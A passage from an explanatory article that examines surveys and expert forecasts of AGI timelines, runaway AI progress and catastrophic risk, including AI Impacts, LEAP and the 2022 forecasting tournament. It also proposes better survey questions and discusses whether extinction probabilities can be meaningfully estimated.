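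They were right about Etzioni's poll, though. A researcher whose opinions matched the results of the 2016 AI Impacts survey would have expected HLMI around 2061 and given it a 5 per cent chance of an "extremely bad" outcome such as human extinction. In Etzioni's poll she would have chosen "more than 25 years" and been counted among the experts who supposedly see no threat, even though AI Impacts' results would place her among the many who give extinction a disturbing probability.

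The option "more than 25 years" also groups someone who expected superintelligence in 2042 with someone who expected it in 2500, and only the second could reasonably leave the problem to later generations. By the end of 2024, AI Impacts' combined forecast for HLMI was 2042, just past Etzioni's 25-year mark.

Journalists must still choose which finding to put first. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) leads with the finding that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. This is evidently the Cybernews survey, in which 48.5 per cent of respondents also expected AI's long-run effects to be fairly good or very good. Another journalist could have written an accurate article headlined "Researchers optimistic about AI" about the same 103 people.

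### Questions that would measure the claim directly

A survey of the incremental-engineering claim would need to ask the same people about all its parts. AI Impacts gave each respondent a random selection of questions, which makes it hard to see how beliefs overlap. Cybernews put its questions to one small group, so it could learn more about the overlap by cross-tabulating the answers it already has.

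The survey should start with definitions. The organisers could give respondents the Cybernews definition of AGI and use "continued engineering" in its broad sense, which includes improved techniques and designs as well as more compute and data. They could also specify that an advance as large as the transformer counts as a fundamental new idea, but one as large as reasoning models does not. Respondents may dislike where that line falls, but they would at least be answering the same question. The AAAI survey's phrase "current AI approaches" didn't ensure that.

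Everyone would then answer four questions:

1. Assume that people contribute no fundamental new idea from now on, but engineering continues. What is the chance that AGI will exist by 2035, by 2050, and ever?
2. Assume that AGI exists by 2050 under those conditions. What is the chance that, within five years of its arrival, AI will make as much progress every month as it made in the whole of 2026, without needing people to do the research?
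3. Assume that this also happens. What is the chance that it will lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of control?
4. Keep only the assumption in question 1. What is the chance that AGI by 2050, the runaway and the catastrophe will all happen?

The fourth answer is a check on the others. If someone gives 70 per cent for AGI by 2050 and 70 per cent for each of the next two questions, her fourth answer should be 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 per cent. She thinks each step is likely once the earlier ones have happened, but the whole sequence probably won't happen. If she answers 60 per cent instead, the survey could show her both numbers and ask which she wants to change.

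The organisers should decide what counts as accepting the claim before seeing any answers. One reasonable rule would require a probability of more than 50 per cent for AGI by 2050, more than 50 per cent for the runaway, and at least 10 per cent for the catastrophe, since an unlikely danger can still be serious. They should also publish the share who accept the claim under stricter and looser rules, so that readers can see how much the result depends on the rule.

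Several additions would deal with the objections to existing surveys. Before the survey mentions any danger, respondents could describe the worst outcome from AI that they consider at least 5 per cent likely. This would show how many think of extinction unprompted. Each question should allow the answer "I can't give a meaningful estimate", so that people who think this don't have to invent a number. A random half of respondents could receive a version of question 1 in which neither people nor AI systems contribute a fundamental new idea. If their estimates were much lower than the other half's, many researchers would be counting on AI to come up with such an idea.

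If 1,000 randomly chosen researchers answered and 20 per cent accepted the claim, the margin of error would be about 2.5 percentage points. Non-response would still be a bigger problem than sample size. But four questions take only a few minutes, so the organisers could phone a random sample of the people who ignored the email and ask them the same questions.

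## How good have researchers' forecasts been?

AI researchers have predicted some specific milestones too early and others too late, though on tests of AI ability their errors since 2022 have mostly been underestimates. Their forecasts of runaway progress and human extinction have no track record, because neither has happened. Grace and colleagues warn that the people they survey are experts in AI research, not in forecasting, and might lack expertise in the non-technical factors that affect how AI develops.

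### Four tasks from the 2016 survey

Enough has happened since 2016 to check, at least roughly, the median forecasts that researchers gave AI Impacts that year for four specific tasks:

| Task | Forecast in 2016 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker | About 2020 | The program Pluribus beat elite professionals at six-player poker in 2019 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-shop employee | About 2022 | A leading robot in 2022 still took well over a minute per garment |
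| Write a high-school history essay that would get a high grade | 2026 | GPT-4 got the top grade on an advanced high-school exam in US history in 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates | About 2050 | A model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 118 out of 120 on a past Putnam paper in 2025 |

The poker forecast was about right, and the laundry forecast was too early. AI did the other two tasks sooner than researchers expected, the essay by about three years and the Putnam by about 25. None of these results exactly matches the task in the forecast. For example, GPT-4's exam included multiple-choice questions as well as essays, and the DeepSeek model worked on problems that had been public for almost a year.

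AI Impacts counts a task as feasible once one of the best-funded laboratories could get AI to do it within a year if it chose to. The lack of a success is therefore only weak evidence that a task is infeasible, since perhaps no laboratory tried hard enough. For this reason, the laundry forecast may be less wrong than it looks.

Researchers gave later dates in 2023 than in 2016 for most of the repeated tasks, but this is partly an artefact of the survey's method, so it is not clear evidence that the 2016 group was too optimistic. AI Impacts kept the old tasks in the survey whether or not AI had already done them, and its gamma curves start on the survey date, so they can't place a milestone in the past. A task forecast for 2020 was bound to get a later date in 2023, even if a program had done it in 2019.

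Most of the forecasts from 2023 are not yet due. Respondents gave at least an even chance that by 2028 AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch and fine-tune a language model by itself. They also gave AI an even chance of proving publishable mathematical theorems by 2045, which already looks much too late, since advanced systems had begun to tackle unproved conjectures by January 2026.

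### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a competition with more precise questions. In 2022 the institute brought together 169 experts and "superforecasters", people with an unusually accurate record of predicting world events, to make forecasts and try to persuade one another. By the time of the review, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers.

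On AI, both groups had expected too little. The table shows the probability that each gave to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

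The Brier score, a common way to grade such forecasts, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and anyone who always answers 50 per cent gets 0.25. For the Olympiad, the superforecasters' 2.3 per cent scores (1 − 0.023)², or about 0.95, and the experts' 8.6 per cent scores about 0.84, so both groups did much worse than if they had answered 50 per cent.

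However, all four results depended largely on language models improving faster than people expected, so the forecasting errors are closer to one large mistake than four independent ones.

The forecasters underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram. The median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 320,000 and experts 600,000. The experts had predicted more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, so their forecasts were closer for AI and further off for climate technology. Across all the questions that each group answered within its expertise, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

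Individual forecasters in both groups easily outperformed educated members of the public. But they failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably because individual errors partly cancel out, though this doesn't remove errors that most forecasters share, such as underestimating language models.

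### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Since June 2025, the institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which questions the same people repeatedly. The panel launched with 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists, 119 specialists in AI policy, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Twenty of the industry members worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the project's white paper, experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, about three times as long as an AI Impacts survey takes.

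Fewer than a quarter of LEAP's experts are computer scientists, so its "median expert" is not the median AI researcher. This may matter little, because when the institute compared the expert groups with one another 408 times in the first three surveys, it found a statistically significant difference in only 32 cases (7.8 per cent). Chance alone would produce about 5 per cent.

Most LEAP questions concern something that will become public, such as a test score or a government statistic, so the institute can check who was right. Early results repeat the pattern from the tournament. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI system would solve 14 per cent of the hard problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts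 and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert "is substantially underestimating" progress.

That conclusion rests partly on a very small test. A reader pointed out that the problem set had only 15 hard problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each, and together they had solved three different problems. Going from three problems to five is a less dramatic advance than is suggested by a 2030 forecast coming true four years early.

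A second underestimate is harder to dismiss. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, LEAP asked experts to forecast METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete, this time with an 80 per cent success rate. The record was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3.1 hours. Most of the progress experts expected by December had happened before the survey closed.

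### LEAP on AGI and catastrophe

In the same survey, LEAP asked about AGI, which it defined as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do this on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most LEAP panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that, if this happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. The median superforecaster gave the same 80 per cent chance and a date of 2047.

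The 2050 date is conditional on the panel agreeing at some point this century, so it doesn't mean that experts give AGI an even chance by 2050. Someone who held both median views would give an overall probability of 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 per cent, for 2050. That figure would reach 50 per cent only in the late 2050s, when the conditional probability reached 62.5 per cent.

LEAP's date for AGI is later than AI Impacts' dates for HLMI (2047 in the 2023 survey and 2042 in the 2024 one), even though HLMI also includes physical work. The mix of professions on LEAP's panel may explain some of the difference. The wording may too, since AGI could exist for years before most panellists agreed that it did.

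The panel now expects AI to have a larger impact by 2040 than it did in summer 2025. In both surveys, 264 experts and superforecasters rated that impact on LEAP's ten-point scale of past technologies, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

In May and June 2026, LEAP asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 per cent of the world's population within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' medians for slow and rapid AI progress. The overall medians come from Insider.gr, a Greek news site summarising a Bloomberg article.

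| Median forecast of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, overall | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Superforecasters, overall | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |

"Rapid" means that by 2030 AI can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks. Even then, the median expert gave a 90 per cent chance that no such catastrophe will happen this century. Panellists disagreed about whether smaller disasters would come first and frighten governments into acting, but the median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage.

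AI Impacts' medians for extinction or permanent disempowerment were 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the year and the wording. The LEAP experts' overall figure of 5 per cent by 2100 isn't directly comparable, because it is for a tenth of people dying, which could happen without humanity losing control of its future, or vice versa.

### The dispute over LEAP's scenarios

LEAP's first report said that the average expert saw a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress by 2030 and a 28 per cent chance of slow progress. Critics pointed out that LEAP hadn't asked for these probabilities. It had described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios and asked experts to forecast what percentage of the panel would choose each one in December 2030 as the closest to reality.

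A predicted share of votes is different from the probability that an answer will win. Suppose one panellist is sure that exactly 23 per cent of the panel will choose "rapid". Another thinks there is a 23 per cent chance that everyone will choose it and a 77 per cent chance that nobody will. Both could reasonably answer "23 per cent", but the first is certain that "rapid" will lose the vote, while the second gives it a 23 per cent chance of winning.

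Another problem was that panellists couldn't answer "none of these", so someone who expected even less progress than the slow scenario describes would still have to choose it. A scenario can also be "closest to reality" without being true. The institute accepted the criticism and now reports that the average expert thinks 23 per cent of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. That figure is therefore not a valid weight for combining LEAP's catastrophe forecasts for slow and rapid progress.

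### Whether anyone can forecast extinction

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that forecasters of AI extinction draw on no special knowledge. In September 2026 they republished their 2024 essay as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*. In their view, a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways.

One way to forecast a risk is to count similar past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and choosing a slightly different group might change the answer by about 20 per cent. There is no such group for human extinction caused by AI. Forecasters have tried comparing it to the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but none of these shows how likely people are to build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

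Another way to estimate a risk is to calculate it from a reliable theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroid impacts, with help from past observations, because an asteroid is a purely physical system. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI and society will develop, so forecasters have to rely on their own judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor consider that too weak a basis for burdensome policies such as restricting the open release of AI models, because a government that limits people's freedom owes them a better reason than a forecaster's estimate.

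A good record on other questions doesn't show that a forecaster can estimate the risk of extinction, because scores barely distinguish between forecasts of rare events. If one forecaster gives extinction a 1 per cent chance this year and another gives it 0.01 per cent, their estimates differ by a factor of 100. Their forecasts can be scored only if humanity survives the year, and their Brier scores would then be 0.0001 and 0.00000001. A single ordinary question would affect their overall scores far more than that difference.

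In The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), the philosopher Carissa Véliz concludes that predictions vary so much "because we are clueless". One group of nine forecasters gave a 30.5 per cent chance that AI will kill most of humanity by 2200, while the tournament's superforecasters gave a 0.38 per cent chance of extinction by 2100. The different outcomes and deadlines explain some of the gap, but probably not all of an 80-fold difference. But Véliz also thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth, so she must see some reason to prefer the lower number.

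Narayanan and Kapoor give a persuasive argument against treating any figure as a measurement. It applies equally to low figures, so it doesn't support the claim that the risk is negligible. They don't object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises LEAP. Governments still have to make decisions in the meantime. Sarma and colleagues suggest treating forecasts as scenarios to prepare for without first agreeing on the odds, as defence planners do with a possible war over Taiwan.

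The surveys are still useful as evidence of what researchers believe. The answers to AI Impacts refute the claim that nobody in the field is worried about extinction, even if every probability in them is a guess. Grace and colleagues conclude that the concern is "widely held" and not limited to a few experts. The public warnings by Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano that Semafor reported would be enough to refute the same claim, but only a survey can show that the concern extends well beyond famous researchers.

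### From test scores to runaway progress

In the 2022 tournament, participants who were more accurate on the short-term questions were neither more nor less worried about the long-term risks, and every correlation was close to zero. The tournament therefore doesn't support the idea that people who keep underestimating AI's test scores must also be underestimating the chance of a runaway. This is a weak test, because many of the 38 questions had nothing to do with AI, but the results give no reason to trust either the worried or the unworried more because of their record.

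Forecasting a test score is also a different problem from forecasting runaway AI. A forecaster can extend the trend from several years of results on the same test, and in the tournament this simple method did at least as well as individual experts. Runaway AI would break the trend. If such a break happened once in a hundred years, a rule that always predicted no break would be right in 99 of those years and earn an excellent score, but it would miss the break.

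Better test scores may not settle whether a runaway has started. METR (2025) and the institute ran a small pilot in which eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters predicted how much progress would speed up given various hypothetical results on tests of AI's research ability. METR ran the pilot because experts disagree about what such results imply. Some expect automated AI research to transform the economy, while others doubt the effects would be so dramatic. Two people could therefore forecast every test score correctly and still disagree about whether AI's contribution to its own improvement will keep growing or fade.

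The underestimates are more relevant to the earlier parts of the incremental-engineering claim. If AI keeps reaching test scores sooner than forecasters expect, their dates for AGI may also be too late, though high test scores don't guarantee ability at everything else. The tournament's next questions will be settled in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and the experts 9 per cent.
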